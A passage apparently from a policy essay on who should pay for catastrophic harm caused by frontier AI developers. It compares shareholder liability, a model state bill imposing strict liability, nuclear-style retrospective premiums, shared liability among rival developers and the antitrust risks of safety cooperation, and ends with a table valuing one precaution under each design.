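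Collecting the money was also difficult. Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller found that receivers of failed national banks collected only about half of what they demanded from shareholders. Some shareholders tried to sell their shares before the bank failed, and Congress responded in 1913 by keeping sellers liable for 60 days after the sale.

Bank shareholders were often local people who knew the managers, while the shareholders of Alphabet or Anthropic include large funds that couldn't judge whether a model was safe. Double liability would better suit a developer with a few large owners. Applying it to existing shareholders would be hard to defend, because they invested under a rule that limited their losses. Congress could avoid this problem by covering only shares issued after a notice date.

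The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, is narrower. It would make a frontier developer strictly liable for harm that kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, does more than $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. It would extend this liability to companies that control the developer only if they have day-to-day authority over how it builds, tests or releases models, and it would exempt passive investors and lenders.

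The model bill's test for when a parent company is liable is close to the one the Supreme Court adopted in *Bestfoods*, after which subsidiaries polluted more. A parent could avoid liability under the bill by leaving daily decisions to its subsidiary, so SpaceX's liability for xAI would depend on who directed xAI's work.

The bill does more to stop developers from passing liability to other companies. If one frontier developer trained a model and another modified it, victims could collect the full damages from either, and the two could then split them according to how much each had contributed to the harm. Ordinary customers would owe nothing under the bill, and because it voids contract terms that force reimbursement, OpenAI couldn't use its terms of service to recover these damages from a start-up. OpenAI could still raise its prices, but the start-up would know the cost before it signed.

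A developer could avoid the bill by training with slightly less computing power than the proposed threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The bill gives no credit for care. It would take effect 90 days after enactment, but it doesn't state whether it covers models already on the market.

The model bill's damage threshold creates a better incentive than the one in Illinois's SB 3444, which would protect developers from claims over the largest accidents. Under the model bill, a safeguard that reduced the damage from $10 billion to $900 million could spare the developer strict liability.

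### Making rivals pay

The US nuclear industry's insurance scheme is one way to raise more money than a single company has. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes how the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined private insurance with a federal backstop. In 1975 Congress added retrospective premiums, which reactor owners pay only after a serious accident, even if it happened at another owner's plant. Each site now carries $500 million of ordinary insurance. If an accident costs more, owners must pay up to about $158 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. With around 95 reactors, that adds up to about $15 billion in further cover.

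Owners have never had to pay these premiums, because the claims from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island stayed within the ordinary insurance. After the accident, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants. In 1988, the institute's criticism of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where operators had slept on duty, helped force out the owner's top executives.

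The premiums probably didn't cause this monitoring. In 1979 an owner risked only $5 million per reactor, and Congress didn't raise the figure to $63 million until 1988. Owners had more to fear from a second accident, which might have led the government to close every plant. AI developers could face a similar danger, since a disaster at one company might lead Congress to stop them all.

A reactor's safety record doesn't change its retrospective premium, so a careful owner pays as much as a careless one. Care lowers only the ordinary premium, which the industry's insurer adjusts after inspecting the plant, as Trout notes. The act also limits what the industry owes in total. Weil thinks a limit makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophes.

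*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a similar system for AI, but without a fixed limit. If a developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay in full, the other frontier developers would cover the rest. Friedman would normally make the responsible company use up its own money first, so that it couldn't take risks at its rivals' expense.

Suppose the developer with $4 billion caused the $10 billion harm, and four rivals split the remaining $6 billion equally. Even if the rule were certain and payment immediate, the $50 million precaution would be worth only $40 million to that developer. But it would save each rival 1% of $1.5 billion, or $15 million, so any one of them would gain by offering the developer the missing $10 million, perhaps as free safety software or the loan of its engineers. The scheme works through such bargains, but each rival would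 prefer that another one paid.

Careful companies might have to pay for careless ones. Friedman wants each developer's share of an accident's cost to reflect its riskiness, which the government would estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. Making a model safer doesn't reduce any of these. Google could therefore owe the largest share of the cost of a smaller rival's accident, however careful Google had been. Google might then have less money for its own precautions, or demand rules that kept small rivals out of the market.

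Monitoring could also turn into collusion. An agreement to delay new models until they pass a test looks much like an agreement to delay them to keep prices high. Friedman believes courts would accept genuine safety agreements but still favors an explicit antitrust exemption to remove any doubt. A narrow exemption for sharing test results and safety tools would be less risky than one that let rivals agree on release dates.

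The government has begun to consider where that line should be. In February 2026, the US antitrust agencies asked for comments on new guidance for cooperation between competitors, according to the Mercatus Center. PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026) lists a bipartisan Senate bill from July on how antitrust law applies when companies share information about the risks of frontier models. The bill was still in committee and will lapse with the current Congress in January.

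A mutual insurer owned by all the frontier developers could create a less obvious form of collusion. Under negligence law, courts often judge a company by its industry's normal practice. Trout warns that a single insurer would therefore have a reason to keep the industry's standards low, because higher standards would expose its customers to more claims. Strict liability removes that reason, because developers are liable for harm they cause even if they met the industry's standards.

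### What the precaution is worth under each design

The table shows how much the $50 million precaution would be worth to the developer with $4 billion if the rule were certain, proof were easy and payment were immediate.

| Design | Value to the developer | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $40 million | – |
| 40% discount for documented care | $40 million | – |
| $2 billion of insurance, flat premium | $40 million | – |
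| $2 billion of insurance, premium based on risk | $60 million | The insurer can see that the precaution works |
| Shareholders owe another $4 billion | $80 million | Victims can collect it |
| A wealthy parent owes the rest | $100 million | The parent can't escape through its structure |
| Punitive damages for near misses | $100 million | The precaution prevents small accidents and large ones equally |
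| Rivals owe the rest | $40 million | Rivals may offer more |

The discount adds nothing here because 40% off a $10 billion bill leaves $6 billion, which would still bankrupt the developer. It helps only companies that can pay, so it suits Google better than a small developer. Insurance would cover $2 billion on top of the developer's own $4 billion, and a one-percentage-point fall in the chance of an accident would cut a fair premium by $20 million. The figure for near misses assumes ten small accidents for every large one and punitive damages of $600 million for each small accident.

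These values shrink if the developer doubts that the rule will come. At a 50% chance of adoption, the precaution would be barely worth its price with a wealthy parent company or punitive damages for near misses, and not worth it otherwise. The other designs therefore need early notice as well. If Congress announces a date only after the next disaster, it will be too late to affect the models that caused it.
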